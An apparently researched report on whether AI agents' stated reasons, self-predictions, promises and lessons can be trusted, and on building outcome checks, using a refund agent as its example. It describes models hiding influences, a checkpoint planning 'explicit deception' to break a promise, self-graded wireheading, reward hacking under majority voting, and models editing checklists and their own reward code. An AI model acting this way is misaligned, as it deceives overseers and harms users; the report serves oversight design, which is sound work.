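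Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts the best-known earlier result, from Chen and colleagues in 2025. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make a model use hints for reward more often, and the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 70% of these, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer key obtained without authorisation (79%), and least often acknowledged being told that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (36%).

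DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 75% in the other, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scores therefore don't show that reasoning became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Scores also depend on the judge. A method that began with a keyword search found that models acknowledged the professor's opinion 97% of the time, while an LLM judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on it found 54%. The two methods differ in how they classify cases where a model mentions the professor and then presents the answer as its own conclusion. The rates are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often an agent's reasons are true.

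By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of reasoning texts but 29% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in a final answer. Young sees this as suppression. It may also be that reasoning often restates the question, including the hint, while an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will miss most of the disclosures.

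The results are less encouraging when information comes from tools, as much of an agent's does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences and asked for help with a contested matter, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The information came in the user's message or, in the same words, in a tool's output. When an answer followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to have recorded a decision to tailor it if the information had come from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tool outputs by at most 7 points.

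Adapting an answer to a user is usually acceptable, so the models had little obvious reason to hide it. Reasoning can apparently leave out an important influence without any attempt at concealment. It can also leave out a model's apparent awareness of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

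### Self-knowledge

An agent that says "I would never do that" is making a claim about its own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such claims by measuring how often models showed a behaviour under different conditions and asking each model to predict its own rates. It tested 12 model configurations in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one evaluation, the conditions were academic subjects, and each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer in each subject when a user objected.

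A good prediction could come from general knowledge of how AI systems behave rather than from self-knowledge, so Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
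|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35), and the average of other models' measured behaviour matched it better still (0.53).

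The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, though given the uncertainty they could be modestly better.

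When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what could already be predicted from other models' behaviour. In the tests with many steps, the models saw only the opening situation, and predicting a long interaction from that would be hard even for an agent that knew itself well.

Other experiments have found that models have real access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a pattern of internal activity representing a concept to a model's processing, then asked the model about its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes one such test, in which the model is told that a researcher can insert "thoughts" and is asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The visible text doesn't reveal the concept, so a model that names it must be drawing on something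 internal. The first study concluded that models have a limited form of introspective awareness and answer accurately in some circumstances, but that it is unclear how this carries over to ordinary conditions.

Models' internal states may also contain information that their reports leave out. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a hidden signal carrying up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept the researchers had injected, roughly enough to pick one of three equally likely options. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that changing a model's internal state changed its report even when the visible text stayed the same, and that further processing before the answer regulated what the model expressed.

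These findings are compatible with the poor predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found, because the two kinds of experiment test different things. An injected concept is present inside the model while it answers, whereas a tendency to give in to pushback exists only as a pattern across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single step of the model's processing may represent that tendency. If they are right, better introspection on what is present during an answer would do little to make a claim like "I always run the tests" more reliable, because that claim is also about a pattern.

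### Promises

A promise is a prediction that the agent can choose to make true. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models keep promises when they believe breaking them would earn a reward.

The researchers used checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint further on invented documents that presented claims as fact. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The models acquired a belief about the grader from this training rather than from an instruction in the prompt, which they might have recognised as a test.

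Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
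| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint therefore kept its promise 13% of the time under one belief and 91% of the time under the other. The promise did not help predict which would happen, because the task required it in both conditions. In one run, which the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled that the leadership objected to broken commitments, worked out that the tests would fail if it kept the promise, and planned to make the promise and then edit the file. In its reasoning, it described this plan as "explicit deception".

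The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the extra documents, so the belief that completion is rewarded had little effect on its behaviour, whereas the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed it. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, belief similarly had a large effect late in training and a small one early on.

Related experiments on coding style count against the possibility that the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints in those experiments and found that the grader's preferences gained influence during training, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, had much the same outcomes throughout. But they tested promises on only two checkpoints of one model family, neither of which was a released product.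 The 87% therefore shows that training can produce a model whose promises depend on what it predicts a grader will reward, but it doesn't estimate how often today's agents break promises.

### Lessons and second attempts

Writing down what went wrong may help an agent do better on its next attempt. *Reflexion* (2023) popularised a method in which the agent turns the signal from the environment after a failure into a short written lesson, then reads it before trying again, with no change to its weights. Success rates rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds on simulated household tasks, by 20 points on questions that require combining facts, and by up to 11 points on programming problems.

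Those gains combine the effects of another try, the information that the last one failed, and a lesson to read. Only the lesson comes from the agent's reflection.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models can perform worse on reasoning tasks when they reflect on their answers and correct them without outside feedback, presumably because they sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

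How much user feedback helps depends on its content. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in responses and had models revise them. Gemini-3-Flash revised successfully 82% of the time with no feedback, 85% when a simulated user said only that the response was wrong, and 91% when the user pointed to the problem. In one of the four groups of tasks, saying only that the response was wrong led to slightly worse results than giving no feedback.

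*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) examines the lesson more closely, using an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code. An external check signalled to the agent when it had failed. The agent solved 38.8% of the tasks at the first attempt, and 49.7% at least once in three independent attempts with no lesson.

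In the paper's own method, the agent writes a lesson after a failure and then trains a small add-on to its weights on examples of the corrected behaviour. This raised success to 55.8%. Giving the agent its reflections as text did 10.3 points worse than training them into the weights, which would place it at about 45%, below plain retrying. That comparison isn't quite fair to the written reflection, because plain retrying allowed three attempts and the reflection only a single retry. Still, much of what looks like learning from a mistake can come from retrying with an outside check that recognises success. Six plain attempts matched the trained lessons, although the trained lessons needed only about two attempts per task.

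Lessons have a clearer advantage when the same task returns. Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed and presented each one three more times, allowing up to two attempts each time. With plain retrying, the agent corrected 42 tasks on the first presentation, but only 18 stayed corrected through all three. With lessons trained into the weights, it corrected 52 and kept 35. More than half of the plain corrections and a third of those that came with training failed to last, so a supervisor who sees an agent get a case right after a correction has weak evidence that the problem is gone.

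A lesson can also be wrong. *Hippo* (2026), a study of agents that store their experience, describes a task in which the agent had to find which of a user's software projects had more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. An early version of the system could see the expected answer, "N/A", and saved a lesson advising the agent to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks where some projects did pass, the agent retrieved the lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version saved a procedure for sorting the projects and checking their star counts, and the agent then succeeded every time. The researchers had changed more than one thing between versions, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

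*The Memory Trap* (2026) defines an agent's written note as too broad if it covers situations in which the agent's experience doesn't justify the behaviour that the note recommends. Suppose a supervisor tells a refund agent that it may skip a manager's approval for refunds under $20, which make up 60% of its cases. If the agent writes "refunds under $20 don't need approval" and follows the note exactly, it skips approval only when it's allowed to. If it writes "refunds don't need approval" and follows that, it also skips approval in the other 40% of cases, where it shouldn't. Even if its note is accurate, the agent may apply it to situations that the note doesn't cover.

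### Feedback that the agent does not apply

An agent can agree with a correction and still make the same mistake. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models do not make full use of external feedback. It ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the material and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Changing how the models' answers were sampled helped only modestly.

Small models may repeat failed actions partly because they copy text already in the transcript. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined what happens when an agent's tool call fails and both the call and the error message stay in the transcript. All six models became more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before they had seen it fail. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the text. The error message had only a weak effect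 and did not always make repetition less likely.

Whether a model objects to a mistake also depends on whose mistake it appears to be. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from an outside source. The models then pointed out and rejected the errors more often. Telling them to distrust their own reasoning, while leaving the claim in it, did not have this effect. The models could often work out the right answer, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain why they failed to object.

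Agents do much better with precise instructions. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, some feedback specified the missing field, the revision format and the need to tie the value to a source the agent had inspected. Where the timing allowed a repair, agents succeeded in 91 of 99 cases in one group and 109 of 126 in another. This is good evidence that agents can carry out an explicit correction, but much weaker evidence that they will recognise a similar problem later, when nobody tells them which field is missing.

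### What these statements are still good for

An agent's stated confidence is most useful before the work starts, when it can help decide which jobs need a stronger model or a person, provided someone has compared the agent's past figures with results. After the work, it is better to ask what might be wrong. In one task that Kaddour and colleagues studied, an ordinary reviewer gave a change an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems gave it 25% and explained that a later step would leave the new field out of the output. The change did fail, and an engineer could have checked the explanation in a few minutes without trusting the 25%.

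An agent's stated reasons are more useful as evidence when they incriminate it. If its reasoning mentions a leaked answer or a plan to break a promise, an investigator can look for that specific behaviour in the action log. The absence of such mentions should not reassure anyone, because models often leave out what influenced them. If a designer can't measure a behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking what AI agents in general would do, or measuring a similar model, instead of asking the agent about itself.

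A supervisor can use an agent's promise or written lesson to decide what to test. "I will verify every refund before I confirm it" specifies an action, a time and a kind of case, so the supervisor can check whether the agent does this in the next batch of refunds. If the agent says only "I understand the issue now", it makes sense to ask what it will do differently.

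## Deciding when feedback should use outcomes and when it should use self-reports

An agent's stated confidence or promise can be useful to a reader as long as it doesn't affect the agent's reward. If it does, training pushes the agent towards whatever statement gets the most reward, and the agent can usually make that statement without doing the work.

### When the agent grades itself

The simplest case is a model that does a task, gives itself a grade between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) analysed and then tested this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* "Wireheading" means controlling the measurement of a reward instead of doing what the reward is for. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

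Their argument is a short lemma with two assumptions. The agent can always give itself the top grade, which pays 1. Honest work with an honest grade pays at most *r*, which is less than 1 because the work is imperfect. Rewards one step later count for a fraction γ of their value, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The proof has three steps:

1. An agent that grades itself 1 in every round collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No reward is higher than 1, so no strategy can collect more.
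2. An agent that grades itself honestly once, and afterwards does as well as possible, collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ).
3. The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − *r*, which is more than zero.

The agent therefore always does best by grading itself 1, however much it values the future. If honest work earns a reward of 0.8, each honest grade lowers the agent's reward by 0.2.

The lemma doesn't imply that the agent will do bad work. A good summary with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the reward does nothing to preserve the quality of the work. The lemma also describes the best strategy, which a particular training run may not find.

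Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They used three conditions. In *Control*, the reward was an external score and the model did not grade itself. In *Honest*, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade was used as the reward.

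Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade, where the grade was the reward, and about 0.55 in Honest, where the reward ignored the grade. Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 in Selfgrade, but its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control, so its summaries got worse as well as its grading. Inflation was smaller on tasks with clear right and wrong answers. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and roughly zero or negative in Honest. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right in Selfgrade but still inflated its grades.

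The 0.55 probably overstates the models' ordinary overconfidence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. This doesn't undermine the comparison between conditions, since both used the same score.

The experiment was small, covering two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three tasks, and 500 rounds of training on 100 examples per task. A larger model might not inflate its grades, or might do so more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn that taking the grade out of the reward may not be enough, because a model that understands its situation could still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

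### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Developers have good reason to want rewards that come from the model itself, because correct answers to hard problems are expensive to obtain. One common method rewards the model's confidence, measured by how strongly its internal probabilities favour particular next words. Another, majority voting, has the model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that gave it. Both are harder to cheat than a self-grade, because the model can't get the reward just by writing "1" as its grade. But neither checks the answer against anything outside the model.

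Both methods can work, at least for a while. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) proposed using confidence as the only reward, on the grounds that models tend to be less confident when they lack knowledge. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose along with confidence. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used majority voting to roughly double a model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. On two of their three training sets, majority voting did as well as training on the true answers.

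On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains that voting can help even though the majority is often wrong, because each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of problems. If the wrong majorities are wrong in unrelated ways, their adjustments mostly cancel, while the adjustments from right answers point in a common direction. In one model's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Reversing up to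 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same fraction by a shared rule based on response length destroyed it.

The collapse begins when errors become correlated. In the mathematical analysis in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), a bias common to all problems, such as a preference for one answer, is rewarded on every problem at once, while what the model learns about a single problem gets only that problem's share of the reward. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each, so the common bias has longer to grow. In Ding's test on a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it caused the collapse.

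This would explain a puzzling result from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Majority voting was stable on 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. They also tuned five rewards based on confidence or agreement. Nearly every setting eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. When they used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its answer switched between right and wrong on only 3. On the other 22, training only increased its confidence in the answer it already favoured. These rewards mostly strengthen the answers a model already favours, which helps if those answers are usually right.

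Results from other models fit that account. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics, and that a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting they tried. For writing tasks, which have no single right answer, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes confidence-based rewards pushing models towards formulaic text.

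The remedies tend to bring back an outside check. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, which a developer can detect with a small set of problems with known answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the votes to propose an answer but bases the reward on a formal verifier, a program that checks proofs.

A model judging its own finished answers is closer to an agent reporting success. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics to prefer answers it had accepted as correct. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. In a control run that rewarded matches with the true answer, the acceptance rate barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so the inflation came from the self-judged reward. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to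 agree, still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers.

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging did help, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself, so it had an independent answer to compare with. It would help much less on a task that the judge can't do. Zhou had also deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap between the percentage of answers accepted and the percentage correct was only 9 points, since there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

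Self-judgment can also work when checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 24, then checked their own answers. The models briefly learned to exploit their own checking, but its accuracy recovered and their real performance kept rising. This checking takes only arithmetic, though, and few agents' tasks are so easy to check.

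### What economics predicts

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it. The paper shows that when the two parties' preferences differ, the sender will reveal at most which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that messages are more informative when those preferences are closer.

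Suppose the quality of a piece of work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows the quality but wants its supervisor to rate the work 0.1 too high. Exact reports would not stay reliable, because the agent would add a little and the supervisor would learn to subtract it. The agent can still reliably report "poor" for quality below 0.3 and "fine" for anything above. The supervisor rates "poor" work at 0.15 and "fine" work at 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. An agent whose work is worth exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by changing its report. These figures are illustrative, and *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, gives the mathematics (Wolitzky, 2024).

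If the agent wants a rating that is *b* higher than it should be, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*. When *b* reaches 0.25, the line is at zero, so the agent says "fine" about everything and the supervisor learns nothing from its reports.

An agent that is rewarded when its work is accepted wants acceptance whatever the quality of the work. Wolitzky lists this as a case where no message carries information, so the supervisor does best to ignore the agent's claim that the work is complete.

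Real agents' claims are more informative than the theory predicts. On tau2-bench, their claims of success raised the probability of success by about ten percentage points. The theory assumes a sender that picks every message to get what it wants, whereas a language model may report a failure because it learned to report failures. It is safer to read the theory as a prediction of where training will push an agent if acceptance earns the reward. Africa and Ting's models moved in that direction quickly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and information that the sender can withhold but not falsify at the other. Checking an agent's claims moves them towards the second end, because a false claim can then be penalized.

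Rewarding outcomes and ignoring reports altogether is a problem because nobody measures every outcome that matters. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured duties draws the worker's attention away from the others. The main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Factory workers paid by the piece may also produce more at the expense of quality, or take poor care of the machines. The harder it is to measure the competing duties, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

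Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents, with computation in place of the worker's attention. They prove that an agent responding to its evaluation will put too little effort into qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools, because tools can go wrong in pairs as well as individually. An agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 qualities to check, where α is the share of pairs that interact. For example, if α is 0.2 and the designer writes one check per tool, the checks cover 71% of the 7 qualities for 5 tools but 17% of the 295 qualities for 50 tools.

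This is a convincing reason to expect gaps, but the decline is probably less steep in practice, because the count treats all qualities as equally important and one check of the final state can cover many of them. For example, if the right refund reaches the right customer, the order lookup and the payment tool must have worked together.

The fixed wage has no direct equivalent in training, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every attempt. The closest option is to leave a duty out of the reward and rely on what the model already does. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies apply more directly. They recommend putting easily measured duties in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A shop could have one agent issue refunds under a strict check and another read conversations for problems nobody anticipated, with no reward for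 how many it finds. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who can't measure something can instead restrict what the worker does. A developer can do this by withholding a tool.

### Four questions

The choice between an outcome check and a self-report depends on four questions.

Feedback can use outcomes when the agent's claim implies an observable fact. Claims that work was done or checked usually do, but "I wasn't sure which order you meant" does not. If a claim implies no such fact, the designer can ask for a more specific claim that does, or treat it as a self-report and give no reward for it.

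A record that the agent can alter is only another self-report. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained models in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. Models that had learned to flatter users' political views then altered a checklist, without further training, so that unfinished tasks looked finished. After the full series, a model with access to a copy of its training code raised its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials.

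The setting was artificial, the models are old, and the last step was very rare. But altering a checklist takes much less skill than altering training code, and agents often have permission to edit the ticket or status field that a supervisor reads. The safest record is one that another system writes and the agent can only read. If the agent needs write access, the check can compare the record with a copy the agent can't access.

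The choice depends partly on how soon the outcome is known. A refund may appear in the table within seconds, but a customer's complaint may take weeks, and a fault in a software change may go unnoticed for months. A check that blocks completion needs the outcome while the agent is still running, and a training procedure needs it before the next update to the weights. If the real outcome comes too late, the designer can check an earlier fact that usually leads to it, such as passing tests, and accept that the agent will work towards that instead. Or the supervisor can accept the work provisionally and compare the agent's report with the outcome later. In the meantime, the supervisor can use the report to help decide which jobs a person should look at.

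The choice depends partly on the consequences of a false pass and a false fail. In the refund case, a false pass leaves a customer without their money and the shop unaware of it. A false fail may lead the agent to issue the same refund twice.

In training, the pattern of a check's mistakes can matter more than their number. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, the model's performance in most settings stayed close to what it achieved when trained on clean answers. Wilson and colleagues found the same tolerance for random errors but not for errors that followed a rule. A check that errs at random on one task in ten may therefore be a better reward than one that errs on only one in fifty but always accepts the same shortcut, because the agent can learn that shortcut and use it everywhere.

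Here is how the answers might work out for the refund agent. The times are illustrative.

| The agent's claim | Record to check | When it is available | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I issued the refund" | Refund table, written by the payment system | Seconds | Check before the conversation ends |
| "I looked up the order first" | Action log, written by the scaffold | At once | Check before the conversation ends |
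| "This solves the customer's problem" | Complaints and repeat contacts | Weeks | Accept provisionally, compare later |
| "I wasn't sure which order was meant" | None | Never | Use the report, with no reward attached |

### Working out whether a check is worth its cost

Even a good check isn't always worth running. All the figures in this example are invented.

An agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 200. It admits 120 of the failures but reports the other 80, the silent failures, as successes. A check costs $0.50 per task and catches 90% of the silent failures. It also wrongly rejects 2% of good work, and each wrong rejection costs $10 in repeated work and staff time.

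- Running the check on every task costs 1,000 × $0.50 = $500.
- It wrongly rejects 800 × 2% = 16 pieces of good work, which costs 16 × $10 = $160.
- It catches 80 × 90% = 72 silent failures.

The total cost is $660, or $9.17 for each silent failure caught, so the check saves money only if a silent failure costs more than that. The check prevents $3,600 of damage if each failure costs $50, but only $360 if each costs $5, in which case the shop would do better without it.

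In general, the break-even cost is

(number of tasks checked × cost of a check + good work wrongly rejected × cost of each rejection) / silent failures caught

Some changes to the example move the break-even less than one might expect. Work that the agent admits is unfinished doesn't need checking, and leaving out those 120 tasks saves $60 and lowers the break-even to $8.33. Checking a random tenth of the tasks cuts both the cost and the number of failures caught by a factor of ten, so the break-even stays at $9.17. A random sample is still worthwhile if nobody knows how many silent failures there are. If repairing a caught failure costs $4, the break-even rises by $4.

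The number of silent failures matters much more. If there were 8 instead of 80, the check would catch about 7, and the break-even would rise to about $92. A supervisor can therefore check a very honest agent less often, but only after checking it enough to know that it is honest.

Choosing which tasks to check also makes a big difference. Advani's word-frequency classifier caught 72% of the false successes on tau2-bench by flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs. Suppose a classifier did as well here, so that 100 flagged tasks included 58 of the 80 silent failures and 42 tasks done well. Checking only the flagged tasks would cost about $58 and catch 52 failures, at just over $1 each. Checking the other 900 would catch about 20 more, at roughly $30 each. A shop that loses $15 on a silent failure should therefore check only the flagged tasks, even though checking everything would also save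 money compared with checking nothing. This only works while the classifier performs well on the shop's own tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the check keeps catching 90%. An agent that trains against the check may learn what it misses.

### When the agent's report is the better signal

When the agent knows something that no record contains, its report is the right signal, provided that the agent gains nothing by giving one answer instead of another. Similarly, in game theory models of cheap talk, a sender that wants the same thing as the receiver can reveal everything it knows.

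Uncertainty is the most familiar case for using self-reports, since no outcome exists yet when a supervisor is choosing who should do a job. The supervisor still needs to compare the agent's earlier estimates with results, even if the agent has no reason to mislead. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training runs in which a small model's stated confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model had probably read a scale of 0 to 100 as a scale of 0 to 10, so anyone who took the figure literally would have thought it was extremely unsure. If a designer rewards high confidence, however, the agent will report high confidence on every job.

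Outcomes are also not enough when instructions are ambiguous. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order". The database can show that the agent cancelled one of them but not which one the customer meant. A check that counts completed cancellations gives no credit to an agent that stops to ask, so training on it teaches agents to guess. The scaffold should let the agent end its turn with a question without counting this as a failure. If agents then ask about everything, the designer can write both ambiguous and clear test tasks and check whether the agent asks only on the ambiguous ones.

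An agent may also notice a harm that nobody thought to measure. Suppose it is told to clear out a folder and finds the only copy of last year's payroll there. No check covers this, because whoever wrote the task didn't know about the payroll. The lesson from Holmstrom and Milgrom here is to keep incentives weak. Rewarding every warning would lead the agent to send too many, and penalizing every mistaken one would soon lead it to send none. It is better to send the warning to a person, who can check the folder. The check on finished work also shouldn't penalize the agent for stopping.

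Preferences are the last case, and most of the ones that matter are the user's. Only the customer can say whether a refund or a replacement would be better. An agent that has to choose without asking should report what it assumed, for example that the customer wanted the cheaper of two flights rather than the earlier one. The booking record shows which flight the agent chose but not why, and the customer needs the reason to correct the assumption. An agent's statements about its own preferences, such as which of two report formats it finds easier to work with, are also worth hearing, but a better test is to give the agent the same tasks in both formats and see which it handles better.

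## Writing a resolution criterion that words alone cannot meet

After deciding that an outcome should settle a piece of feedback, the designer has to write down which outcome. A resolution criterion is the written condition under which the feedback may be closed. "The agent now verifies every refund" is a poor criterion because it doesn't specify what record would prove it false.

The table gives seven steps for writing a better criterion and applies them to the shop's missing refunds. The entries are invented and assume that the shop owed a refund in all 50 audited conversations and that the other 40 customers received theirs.

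| Step | Entry on the refund ticket |
|---|---|
| 1. State the behaviour and its rate | The agent tells customers it has issued refunds that don't exist. It did this in 10 of 50 conversations (20%). The rate must fall below 5%. |
| 2. Choose the evidence | One row in the refund table with the right customer, order and amount, and no other unexplained changes |
| 3. Protect the record | The payment system writes the table. The agent can request a refund but can't edit a row. |
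| 4. Fix the criterion before the work starts | No errors in the first 59 conversations after the change in which the shop owes a refund |
| 5. Name who may close the ticket | The auditor |
| 6. Allow "could not be checked" | If the table is unavailable or a refund is pending, the case counts as neither clean nor an error |
| 7. Say what reopens the ticket | Four or more errors in a monthly sample of 50, or a new model or scaffold that fails a recheck |

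The shop can pay the ten waiting customers today. The criterion concerns what the agent does afterwards.

### From a complaint to a rate

People often phrase complaints about an agent as judgments of its character, such as calling it careless. The supervisor can make the complaint observable by asking what a person watching would have seen, how often, and in how many cases.

The number of conversations in which a mistake was possible matters as much as the number of mistakes. If only 25 of the 50 audited conversations had involved a refund, the agent would have been wrong in 40% of those 25. A later run of 14 ordinary conversations would then include only about seven that involved a refund.

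The description also has to prevent the agent from avoiding errors by never announcing a refund. The auditor therefore counts a conversation as an error if the refund is missing, whatever the agent said, or if the agent told the customer something that the table contradicts.

### Evidence in the end state

Benchmark designers have already had to define success so that a program can check it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of a conversation with the database that the correct actions would have produced. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the return of the bottle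 is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both figures, $54.04 and $41.64.

This comparison works only if there is a single correct final database. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions to allow only one outcome, then ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities. In a real shop, several outcomes are often acceptable. If the shop may refund a customer to a card or in store credit, a comparison with one correct database will wrongly mark one of those refunds as a failure.

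AppWorld's tests accept alternative solutions and check for unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the whole environment before and after each of 224 office tasks, which exposes changes to unrelated records. The criterion for the refund ticket can likewise list the changes a refund should cause and treat any others as errors until someone explains them. Without this check, an agent could meet the criterion by refunding every customer twice.

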